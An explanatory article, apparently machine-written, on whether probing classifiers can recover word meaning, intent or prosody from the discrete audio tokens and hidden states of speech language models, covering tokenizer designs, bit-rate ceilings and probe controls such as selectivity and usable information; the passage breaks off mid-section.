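# Can probes recover meaning from the discrete audio tokens of speech language models?

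## What are speech tokens, and what would count as meaning in them?

A speech language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a sequence of speech tokens, much as a text language model predicts the next piece of a word. A speech token is one of a finite set of symbols, each standing for a short stretch of audio, typically a few hundredths of a second. In 2021, Lakhotia and colleagues trained such a model, GSLM, on speech tokens without any text. The field has since broadened, and *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counts both "pure" models of tokenised speech and models that join a speech encoder to a text language model as spoken language models.

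People can't read a speech token, such as token 417, the way they can read a text token. To find out what it carries, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the speech from the token or from the vectors that a model computes from it. What a probe can find depends heavily on how the tokenizer produces the token.

### One sentence, there and back

If someone takes 1.2 seconds to say "It's cold in here", a recording at 24,000 samples a second holds 28,800 numbers. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) points out that these numbers are already technically discrete but make poor units for a language model, because the strong dependence between neighbouring samples comes from the signal and has little to do with language. The sequence has to be shortened before a language model uses it.

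Moshi, a spoken dialogue model from the laboratory Kyutai, uses a neural audio codec called Mimi for this. Mimi's encoder has convolutions that shorten the signal by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in total (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). This turns 24,000 samples a second into 12.5 vectors a second, each of 512 numbers. The example sentence becomes 15 vectors, one for every 80 milliseconds. A quantiser then replaces each vector with eight tokens, each picked from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 120 tokens for the sentence, compared with four or five for a written transcript.

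The language model is a large Transformer (the type of network behind current text models) that began as a 7-billion-parameter text model. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in eight audio tokens from the user, eight from Moshi's own speech and one text token, and computes a hidden state from them. A smaller Transformer turns that state into eight new audio tokens, one after another. Mimi's decoder looks up the new tokens' vectors, adds them together and runs the convolutions in reverse to produce 80 milliseconds of sound. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes the same loop, with eight tokens in and eight out per frame.

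This matters for oversight because the model replies without transcribing what the user said. An older voice assistant passes text from a speech recogniser to a language model and then to a synthesiser, so a reviewer can read the text between stages. Moshi does produce a text stream, the "Inner Monologue", but *RetroThinker* (2026) describes it as transcribing only the system's own speech. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) states in its subtitle that it aims to work without text guidance. A reviewer can still run a separate speech recogniser over the recording, which is enough for many purposes. But that transcript comes from a different model and omits the tone of voice, which may have changed the reply. If reviewers could read the tokens or hidden states themselves, they would have something closer to what the model worked with.

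### Four ways to make a token

Every tokenizer rounds. In the standard version, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, set out, a codebook holds $V$ vectors $c_1, \dots, c_V$, and the token for a vector $x$ is the number of the nearest one:

$$q(x) = \arg\min_{i} \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2.$$

The families differ in where $x$ comes from and in what the training rewards.

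**Clustered self-supervised units.** HuBERT is a network that learns from unlabelled audio. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted crude spectral features into 100 clusters. They then hid 200-millisecond stretches of audio and trained a Transformer to predict the cluster numbers in each gap from the surrounding speech. Next they clustered the network's sixth-layer vectors into 500 groups and trained again on these better labels. HuBERT produces one vector every 20 milliseconds. A further round of clustering groups these vectors, and the cluster numbers are the tokens. None of these steps uses text. Researchers call the resulting units "semantic tokens", although Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Audio Tokens*, remark that "phonetic" would describe them better. A newer textless system, *GSLM2* (2026), has no separate clustering step. Its encoder learns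 several parallel streams of units, at different levels of abstraction, during pretraining.

A neural codec is trained to compress sound and rebuild it with good quality. One codebook is far too coarse for that, so codecs use residual vector quantisation, which rounds each vector in stages. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), which introduced the codec EnCodec, describes rounding the vector to the nearest entry in one codebook, computing what is left over, rounding that with a second codebook, and so on.

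For example, the vector $x = (3.2,\ 0.9)$ can be encoded with two codebooks of four entries each. The first codebook has entries 1 = (0, 0), 2 = (4, 0), 3 = (0, 4) and 4 = (4, 4). Their squared distances from $x$ are 11.05, 1.45, 19.85 and 10.25, so the first token is 2. Subtracting (4, 0) from $x$ leaves a residual of (−0.8, 0.9). The second codebook has smaller entries, 1 = (1, 1), 2 = (1, −1), 3 = (−1, 1) and 4 = (−1, −1). Their squared distances from the residual are 3.25, 6.85, 0.05 and 3.65, so the second token is 3. The pair (2, 3) stands for $x$, and the decoder rebuilds it as (4, 0) + (−1, 1) = (3, 1). The distance between $x$ and its reconstruction falls from 1.20 after one stage to 0.22 after two.

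The second token does not determine a location by itself. It leads to (3, 1) after a first token of 2, but to (−1, 1) after a first token of 1. A probe that receives only second-stage tokens gets the corrections without the first-stage values they correct, so a poor score shows little about the codec as a whole.

Real codecs use more numbers. EnCodec produces 75 vectors a second and uses up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries each, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023). DAC, which was built for speech, music and other sound, compresses 44.1 kHz audio about ninetyfold, to roughly 8,000 bits a second (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, 2023).

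**Codecs whose first codebook imitates a self-supervised model.** Mimi is designed to combine the benefits of both kinds of token. Défossez and colleagues trained its first quantiser to produce vectors close to those of WavLM, a self-supervised speech model similar to HuBERT. This made the first token much better at telling speech sounds apart but made the audio worse. They suspected that because the later codebooks had to encode the first one's error, the first had to balance distinguishing speech sounds against preserving audio quality. They then split the quantiser so that one codebook imitates WavLM while a separate seven-stage residual quantiser encodes the same vector, and the decoder receives the sum of their outputs. Strictly speaking, Mimi's second token therefore does not encode the first one's error. SpeechTokenizer, an earlier codec described in *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026),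 instead trains the first stage of an ordinary residual quantiser to imitate HuBERT.

**Tokenizers trained with speech recognition.** *CosyVoice* (2024) splits the encoder of a speech recogniser in two and inserts a quantiser between the halves. The second half still has to produce a transcript, so training encourages the tokens to keep the information needed for spelling. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this design but changes the quantiser. It reduces each vector to a few numbers, rounds each to a whole number and reads the results as the digits of a single token number. It produces 25 tokens a second. This method needs no stored codebook, and two token numbers that share most of their digits are neighbours, whereas HuBERT clusters 17 and 18 may have nothing in common.

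CosyVoice 2 also shows why reconstructed audio is weak evidence of what the tokens encode. Its decoder receives a speaker embedding and a sample of reference speech along with the tokens. If the output sounds like a particular person, the voice may have come from the embedding or the reference sample.

Xiaomi's tokenizer falls between the last family and the codecs. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) trains it from scratch both to reconstruct the audio and to predict text with a language model from the quantised vectors, giving the text loss ten times the weight. Because text helped shape these tokens, recovering words from them with a probe is less surprising than getting the same score on HuBERT units, which are learned without text. The families overlap in other ways too, and Mousavi and colleagues argue that the usual split into "acoustic" and "semantic" tokens no longer sorts them well.

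### How much the tokens could hold

The specifications put a ceiling on the information. A tokenizer that emits $F$ frames a second, with codebooks of $V_1, \dots, V_Q$ entries, can carry at most

$$B = F \sum_{i=1}^{Q} \log_2 V_i$$

bits a second. For HuBERT units with 500 clusters this is 50 × 8.97, or 448. (Guo and colleagues round each codebook up to whole bits, which would make it 450; the formula in *QINCODEC* (2025) keeps the fraction.) For Mimi with 32 codebooks it is 12.5 × 32 × 11 = 4,400. Défossez and colleagues specify eight codebooks, though, and what Moshi actually receives is 1,100 bits a second. *OmniCodec* (2026) tests Mimi with 16 codebooks at 2,200, so any claim about "Mimi tokens" needs the number of codebooks beside it.

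Défossez and colleagues count three to four text tokens per second in a transcript of English speech, using a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At 15 bits per token, the transcript takes 45 to 60 bits per second.

| Representation | Frames or tokens a second | Codebooks | Ceiling, bits a second | Multiple of a 60-bit transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 3–4 | 1 × 32,000 | 45–60 | 1 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 25 | 1 × 6,561 | 317 | 5 |
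| HuBERT units | 50 | 1 × 500 | 448 | 7 |
| Mimi in Moshi | 12.5 | 8 × 2,048 | 1,100 | 18 |
| MiMo-Audio | 25 | 2 × 1,024 and 6 × 128 | 1,550 | 26 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 12.5 | 32 × 2,048 | 4,400 | 73 |
| DAC | 86 | 9 × 1,024 | 7,740 | 129 |
| EnCodec, maximum | 75 | 32 × 1,024 | 24,000 | 400 |

These figures are all upper limits. Real token streams carry less information because a tokenizer uses some entries far more than others. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026) cites the CosyVoice 2 tests, in which a tokenizer with a conventional codebook used only 23% of its 4,096 entries, lowering its limit from 12 bits per token to just under 10. CosyVoice 2's own tokenizer used all 6,561 of its codes.

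Every tokenizer in the table has enough capacity to encode the words several times over, so lack of capacity cannot explain a probe's failure to find words or meanings. Spare capacity is not evidence that the tokens encode them, though, because a codec can use its bits for room echo. A single HuBERT unit takes one of 500 values and lasts 20 milliseconds, while a word in the example sentence lasts about 300 milliseconds. No probe can use one such unit to distinguish among tens of thousands of words. It has to read about fifteen units in a row, and its result then depends partly on how it pools them.

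### What "meaning" could refer to

People who say tokens "capture meaning" may mean any of six things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. A good way to tell them apart is to ask which pairs of recordings a probe should treat as alike and which it should separate.

| Kind of content | Should come out alike | Should come out different |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "here" and "hear" | "cold" and "gold" |
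| Word identity | "cold" from two different speakers | "here" and "hear" |
| Lexical meaning | "cold" and "chilly" | "cold" and "gold" |
| Sentence meaning | "It's cold in here" and "This room is chilly" | "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" |
| Intent | "It's cold in here" and "Please shut the window" | "It's cold in here" as a hint to the host, and as an engineer's report from a cold store |
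| Prosody | Two different sentences with the same rising pitch | "It's cold in here" as a statement, and as a question |

The first five are successive levels, each of which usually depends on the one below. Prosody (pitch, timing and loudness) is separate from them. It is a property of sound, but it can change the highest levels without changing the words. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" with a groan in a sauna is joking.

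Probe results can be hard to interpret because sound and meaning can be correlated. "Cold" and "colder" are close in both, so a probe that detects only sound will appear to detect some meaning too. "Cold" and "gold" sound alike but differ in meaning, while "cold" and "chilly" are similar in meaning but sound different, so these pairs help separate the two. Similarly, a probe that identifies requests may only be detecting the word "please".

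Recovering meaning from the tokens themselves starts at lexical meaning, where "cold" has to lie nearer to "chilly" than to "gold" before any text model is applied. This makes the ladder stricter than some practical uses require, since a probe that recovers the words may be enough if a text model can work out the rest. But the meaning then comes from the text model, which could have derived it from any transcript, and the probe shows only that the tokens encode word identity.

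### Three places to look

Mousavi and colleagues describe the tokenizer as an encoder that produces a vector $z_t$ for each frame, followed by a quantiser that returns a rounded vector $\hat z_t$ and the token numbers $q_t$. Including the language model, there are three places to attach a probe.

The first is the token, either as a bare number or as its codebook vector. As long as no two codebook entries are identical, each form determines the other, so both hold the same information. The vector is easier for a linear probe to read because the probe can use the closeness of neighbouring vectors, whereas with bare numbers it must learn every entry separately.

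The encoder produces a vector $z_t$, which is then rounded to $\hat z_t$. Rounding cannot add information, so the gap between otherwise identical probes on the two vectors estimates how much information rounding removed or made harder to extract. A successful probe on $z_t$ does not show that the tokens hold the same information. Papers that probe HuBERT's layers and then write about "speech tokens" make this mistake. The vector for one frame may also reflect a neighbouring word, because HuBERT's Transformer uses the whole utterance in both directions and Mimi's uses the preceding seconds.

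The third place is the hidden state of the language model, which depends on all the tokens so far and on what the model learned in training, often from text. It cannot contain more information about the recording than the token sequence does, but that information may be much easier for a probe to read, because the model has already pooled it across tokens and can apply its knowledge of language. If "cold" and "chilly" have similar hidden states, the similarity may come from the language model and be absent from the tokens.

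In MiMo-Audio, the language model receives only the token numbers, not the codebook vectors, and learns a new table of vectors for them. It therefore has to learn its own geometry and doesn't inherit any that researchers find in the codebook.

### Which systems of 2026 take tokens in

Many current systems are continuous-input audio models, which take in audio as continuous vectors but produce speech as discrete tokens. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-part model from Alibaba. Its "Thinker" receives audio from an encoder called AuT at 6.25 vectors a second and writes text, and its "Talker" produces codec tokens for the reply. *OmniACBench* (2026) describes a version of AuT that runs at 12.5 vectors a second as a continuous encoder. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) keeps the two-part design and the token output. The small open model in *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) also takes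 in vectors, from a speech-recognition encoder, and outputs tokens from eight Mimi codebooks. Probing the output tokens of these models reveals something about the reply, but not how the model took in the user's speech.

The most prominent system of 2026 with discrete input is Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It turns audio into 20 tokens per frame at 25 frames a second, looks up a learned vector for each token, adds the 20 vectors together, and merges every four frames into one vector for the language model. Some research systems also take discrete input. *PhonoVoxtLM* (2026) feeds a language model a single stream of phonological tokens. It cites DualSpeechLM, which takes in one kind of token and predicts another. Moshi is also still in use, and *RetroThinker* builds on it.

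The language models in MiMo-V2.6 and Qwen3.5-Omni both receive one vector every 160 milliseconds, but only MiMo's vector is computed from discrete tokens. It is a function of 80 tokens, and if the codebook sizes of MiMo-Audio still apply, it can carry at most 584 bits about the sound. Qwen's vector has no such limit. A probe that succeeds on Qwen's hidden states may therefore rely on fine acoustic detail that a tokenizer would have discarded, and a probe's failure on MiMo's tokens is no reason to expect failure on Qwen. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) draws a related distinction for safety testing, where the form of the input affects how far accent and emotion can sway a model's decisions and whether an attacker can manipulate tokens or only the waveform.

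The model in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) predicts both discrete Mimi tokens and continuous vectors, using a separate output head for each. It is unclear whether the large closed products use discrete audio tokens. *OmniVChat* (2026) lists the modalities that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Live accept, but the "continuous audio" in its Gemini entry means an unbroken stream, which a system could tokenise or not.

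## How is a probe for speech built, and when can its result be trusted?

A linear probe on Mimi's codebook vectors has the same form as one on Moshi's hidden states or HuBERT's output. It takes a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, computes a score for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_y, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

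The matrix $A$ has one row per label and $b$ has one number per label. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy over $N$ labelled examples,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

which is the probe's average surprise, in bits, at the correct label. The speech model stays frozen throughout, so training cannot improve the vectors.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) is the standard account of what can go wrong with probes. He treats a probe's score as a function of the probe, the data used to train and test it, the model, and the model's own training data. He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

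### From a recording to a score

Labels in a speech corpus usually apply to words or whole recordings, but each vector represents a frame, so matching word labels to vectors requires knowing when each word occurs. A forced aligner uses a recording and its transcript to estimate when each word starts and ends. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used the aligner WebMAUS on audiobook recordings and gave each frame the label of the word spoken at that moment.

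If the word "cold" runs from 0.31 to 0.62 seconds in a recording, 15 of HuBERT's 20-millisecond frames fall entirely within it, but only three of Mimi's 80-millisecond frames do. The Mimi frames at the word's edges mix "cold" with its neighbours. If the aligner puts the start at 0.34 seconds, 30 milliseconds too late, HuBERT loses one of its 15 frames and Mimi loses one of its three.

The researcher then either classifies each frame separately or pools a word's frames into one vector. Shen and colleagues did not pool, partly to avoid imposing text-like units on a speech model. They sampled up to 15 non-silent frames per recording, about 230,000 in all. The usual way to pool is to take the mean, and this has a limit that follows from the algebra:

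$$A\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (A h_t + b).$$

The probe's score for the averaged vector is the average of its scores for the individual frames, so the order of the frames has no effect. If each vector encoded only its own 20 milliseconds of sound, "tap" and "pat" would have nearly the same average. HuBERT's vectors also reflect the surrounding speech, which reduces the problem. Joining the frames' vectors end to end preserves their order, but the probe then needs many more weights, and shorter words need padding.

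The data is next split into training and test sets. All frames from one recording should go in the same set, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a probe can otherwise score well by recognising the recording. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Shen and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each probe, using cross-validation over values from 0.001 to 100,000. The test score is meaningful only after these steps, and only when compared with the scores of suitable controls.

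### Token numbers and codebook vectors

A linear probe can't use token numbers directly, since token 400 is not twice token 200. Each number is usually converted to a one-hot vector, which for a Mimi codebook has 2,048 entries, all zero except for a 1 at the token's number. Summing these vectors over a word counts how many times each token occurs in it.

For a single token, a linear probe on one-hot vectors amounts to a table with one row of label probabilities per token, and plain counting can fill that table. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) takes this route for Mimi's first codebook, adapting a procedure that the developers of SpeechTokenizer used. It aligns speech sounds with tokens and counts how often each pair occurs together. A common summary of such a table is the phone-normalised mutual information,

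$$\mathrm{PNMI} = \frac{I(\text{phone}; \text{token})}{H(\text{phone})},$$

the share of the uncertainty about the speech sound that the token removes. Counting flatters small samples, though. With 2,048 tokens, 40 sounds and 100,000 frames, the table would show something like half a bit of information even if tokens and sounds had nothing to do with each other. Testing the table on fresh recordings guards against this.

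A probe on codebook vectors can do better or worse than a probe on one-hot vectors. The first codebook in the worked example above has entries at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). If the first and last occur in vowels and the other two in consonants, all equally often, no straight line separates the two groups. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the codebook vectors then gives every entry a probability of one half, while a probe on one-hot vectors, which learns a separate score for each token, is always right. With 2,048 entries and only 500 training examples, codebook vectors usually do better, because most tokens never appear in training. So if one-hot vectors do better when data is plentiful, the geometry of the codebook does not follow the property. Codebook vectors often do better only because there was too little training data.

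For residual codecs, a linear probe on several one-hot vectors adds a separate contribution from each token, so it cannot capture how the second token's meaning depends on the first. A table with a row for every pair of tokens could, but it would need about 4.2 million rows for two Mimi codebooks.

*Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* (2026) narrows the performance gap between tokens and continuous features by passing on a weighted mix of several entries' learned vectors instead of the usual one. The weights carry information that a single token number lacks, so a probe's success on the mix does not show that the token alone was enough.

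Comparing vectors from before and after the rounding step can also be slightly unfair. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) trained probes to tell intonation patterns apart, and probes trained on the codec's unrounded vectors always did at least as well as those trained on its codebook vectors. However, the study tuned the probes' settings on the unrounded vectors and reused those settings for the codebook vectors, which may explain some of the gap.

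### What the controls catch

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still beats chance on test data, information has leaked between the training and test sets, most often because frames from one recording are in both. The shuffle must assign one label to each whole recording or word, because this control can't detect a leak if every frame gets its own random label.

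A finer version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, probed states from a written chain of reasoning to predict whether inserting a state would let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the second control, by an average of about 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. In speech, labels could be shuffled within each speaker or each word position in the sentence.

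Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe can simply memorise. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "cold" might be a 17 wherever it occurs. Since no language model has any reason to encode that 17, the probe must learn it word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early text model whose word vectors depend on context, they probed for parts of speech with 45 possible tags:

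| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the meaningless task. Restricting a probe's size barely lowers its score on the real task, whereas dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

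Selectivity is harder to interpret for speech than for text. Text input identifies each word directly, but a speech probe can learn the random label assigned to "cold" only if the vectors let it recognise "cold" across recordings. High accuracy on the control task is therefore itself evidence that the vectors encode word identity. High selectivity also doesn't rule out sound as an explanation, because real categories often have audible markers, such as the "-ing" on many English verbs, and random labels have none.

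Holding out whole words is a stricter test for lexical meaning. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe cannot do better than chance on a control task for words missing from its training data. If a probe trained on "cold" and "hot" also recognises "chilly" as a temperature word, it cannot have memorised that answer.

Word frequency can make a probe's result misleading. Speakers tend to shorten and slur common words, so a probe trained to separate animals ("dog", "cat") from tools ("awl", "chisel") may succeed using duration alone. Matching the two categories for frequency and length removes that cue. Common words also supply more training examples, so a high average score can hide failure on rarer words.

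Comparison with a randomly initialised model guards against a different mistake, crediting training with something that was already in the signal. Hissing "s" and humming "m" produce different activations in any network, even one with random weights, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal from random features. If accuracy is the only measure, the comparison can hide what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's input vectors through an untrained network, and a probe on its output got 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. The two measures also rank ELMo's first two layers in opposite order, since the first has higher accuracy (97.2%) but lower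 selectivity (26.0).

Finally, a probe may depend on particular voices. A speaker-disjoint split tests for this by putting each speaker entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. *SemBridge* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one to study a text-to-speech model that copies a voice from a short sample. It averaged the model's hidden states over the positions where the model generates speech, then trained a linear probe to identify which of 50 texts the model was speaking. The study used 10 voices, and each of five rounds held out two of them for testing. Holding out voices matters a great deal here because a probe this large can fit almost any labelling of its training data. It has 51,250 weights, and each round would have only 400 training examples if each voice spoke each text once.

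In the ordinary version of the model, the probe's accuracy for Mandarin was 28.4% at layer 6, 84.8% at layer 24 and 47.8% at layer 32, compared with 30.0%, 94.0% and 56.4% for English. Chance is 2% for both languages. Xie and colleagues also trained versions in which one chosen layer had to predict speech tokens from a separate tokenizer. At those layers, the probe scored between 92.4% and 97.8%. They conclude that the extra training made the text easier to read out but did not add information that the ordinary model lacked.

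The split rules out voice as an explanation, but the model receives the text as input, so the result is not evidence that words can be recovered from audio. The model's audio representation is also continuous, and the tokens serve only as training targets. The same 50 texts appear in training and test, so the probe can succeed by using any difference between the texts, even one unrelated to meaning.

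### Measuring in bits

Accuracy on 50 texts and accuracy on two intonation patterns are hard to compare. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure in bits that depends explicitly on who is reading. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after reading $h$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any of them can reach:

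$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right].$$

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction from the uncertainty without $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

For a linear probe, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the ordinary entropy of the labels, because $b$ alone can reproduce the label frequencies when $A$ is zero. The estimate is therefore the label entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy on test data. It is usually somewhat low, because a trained probe is rarely the best one possible.

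If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information. In the vowel and consonant example, the token holds one bit of information about the label. A linear probe can use all of that bit when its input is one-hot vectors, but none of it when its input is the codebook vectors.

The measure also allows computation to create usable information. Xu and colleagues' example is an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. In the same way, a linear probe may get far more from Moshi's hidden states than from the tokens behind them. (The rise between SemBridge's layers 6 and 24 is a less pure case, since attention can fetch information from the text positions as well as rearrange what a state already holds.)

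A probe can rank examples well and still give little information about the label. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings contain a request, so the entropy of the label is 0.081 bits per recording. A probe puts 100 recordings in a "likely" group, including all 10 requests, and the other 900 in an "unlikely" group. It ranks a randomly chosen request above a randomly chosen non-request 95% of the time, counting ties as half. But 90 of the 100 recordings in the likely group are false alarms, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty for each recording in that group, or 0.047 bits averaged over all 1,000. The probe therefore supplies only 0.034 of the original 0.081 bits per recording.

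Underconfidence can have a similar effect. With two equally common labels, a probe that always gives the right one a probability of 0.55 has perfect ranking and accuracy, but its cross-entropy is 0.86 bits, so it supplies only 0.14 of the one bit available. Scaling up $A$ and $b$ recovers the missing bits by making the probe more confident without changing any ranking, though no rescaling could have helped with the requests.

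For a single recording, the same calculation is the log probability the probe gives the true label minus the log of that label's base rate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this figure can be negative, which means the probe would have done better on that recording by ignoring the input. It also notes that the average over a subgroup is not the V-information for that subgroup, because the probe learned from a different mix of examples. This caveat applies when a study reports bits for one accent or one emotion out of a larger corpus.

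### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A recording contains everything a listener needs to understand it. If a researcher attached a speech recogniser and a large text model to the raw waveform and trained the whole system to predict intent, the system would technically be a probe, and it would succeed. Its success would not show that the waveform's air pressure values represent intent. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

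Most researchers respond by keeping the probe simple. A linear probe on one frame cannot recognise speech by itself, so its success depends on processing the model has already done. But when a simple probe fails, the model may still encode the information in a form the probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang also probed ELMo for grammatical links between words, and nonlinear probes still did better than a bilinear probe after tuning for selectivity (92.8% for the best, against 91.0%), so the simpler probe missed some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

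*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes nearly the opposite position. According to Belinkov, it argues that anyone who wants to know how much information a representation holds should use the most powerful probe available. That is a different question from how much information is easy to extract. For speech, ease of extraction is the more interesting question, because the token rates already leave ample room for the words.

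*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best solution is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common one for unknown words, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a linguistic one. The paper instead proposes comparing the information in a representation before and after applying a function to it. Belinkov notes that later work found this criterion and control tasks almost equivalent in theory and in practice, so the choice between them may matter less than the dispute suggests.

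*Probing via Prompting* (2022) recovers parts of speech by prompting the language model itself. This method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the paper had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. A representation can help if it makes words easy to tell apart, and the same problem arises with speech.

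Another response is to penalize the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message can be and still convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs a lot of fitting requires a longer message. The paper applies this measure to a nonlinear probe with low selectivity and reports that, unlike accuracy, it doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

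Selectivity is still the textbook baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it that way. It works best for properties of words. Belinkov considers it unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences, which would include intent, and recommends control datasets for these. In a control dataset, every example has the same value of the property, so the property can't help a model trained on it do its task. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could sometimes recover the property from such models anyway. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the property. Establishing that requires an intervention on the model.

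### Predicting the hidden state from known properties

Shen and colleagues start from two accuracies that can't be compared directly. A probe on wav2vec2, a self-supervised speech model similar to HuBERT, recovered the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in their labels and difficulty, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the representation. A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlated property. For example, a probe for grammatical category may just recognise words, because most words usually belong to one category.

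Their encoding probe runs in the other direction. It predicts each hidden state from a list of known properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The properties for each frame are 25 acoustic measurements, the probabilities of the possible speech sounds, the speaker, grammatical features, and a 100-number vector for the word from fastText, a set of word vectors learned from text. The score is the unexplained variance,

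$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2.$$

The encoding probe predicts the hidden state from several groups of properties. Researchers then remove one group, fit the probe again and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If removing grammar makes no difference while the word vectors are still included, grammar added nothing that the remaining properties didn't already provide. This method is close to measuring V-information, the information that a given class of models can use, in this case information about the hidden state from the properties. Xu and colleagues show that for linear prediction with fixed Gaussian noise, V-information equals explained variance up to a scale factor.

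In the ordinary wav2vec2, and in a version trained further for speech recognition, removing acoustics or speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did, at every layer. So the speaker contributed less, even though it was easier to decode. The gap between what could be decoded and what contributed was largest in a version trained to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker left almost everything unexplained. Removing speech sounds changed almost nothing, yet an ordinary probe could still recover them well above the baseline.

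The team compared wav2vec2 with BERT, a text model, on words and grammar. Word vectors contributed more than grammar in both models. Both contributions were larger in BERT, and speech recognition training increased them in wav2vec2. In both models, grammar and word vectors each contributed something that the other did not, which counts against the idea that probes find grammar in speech models only because they recognise words, at least for the grammatical features on the list.

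In the team's checks, shuffling a group of properties gave nearly the same results as deleting it, so the effects do not come from having fewer inputs. But group size does affect the results. Cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic group, left about 57% of their contribution, and cutting them to 10 left about 29%. Comparing the same property across models is therefore safer than ranking different properties within one model. The training and test data also have to share speakers because the speaker is one of the predictors, so the study does not test whether the findings hold for new speakers.

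The contribution of the fastText word vectors does not settle whether wav2vec2 encodes what words mean. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of spelling, so "cold" is near "colder" because the two words are similar in form as well as meaning. Shen and colleagues treat the vectors as a stand-in for both form and meaning.

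## Do speech tokens carry word meaning or only sound?

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that are close in meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy". If a model's vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "dig" than to the one for "puppy", the model arranges these words more by sound than by meaning.

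### Dog, dig and puppy

Choi and colleagues took their words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks. They looked up each word's speech sounds in a pronouncing dictionary and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Dividing by the length of the longer word puts the result between 0 and 1:

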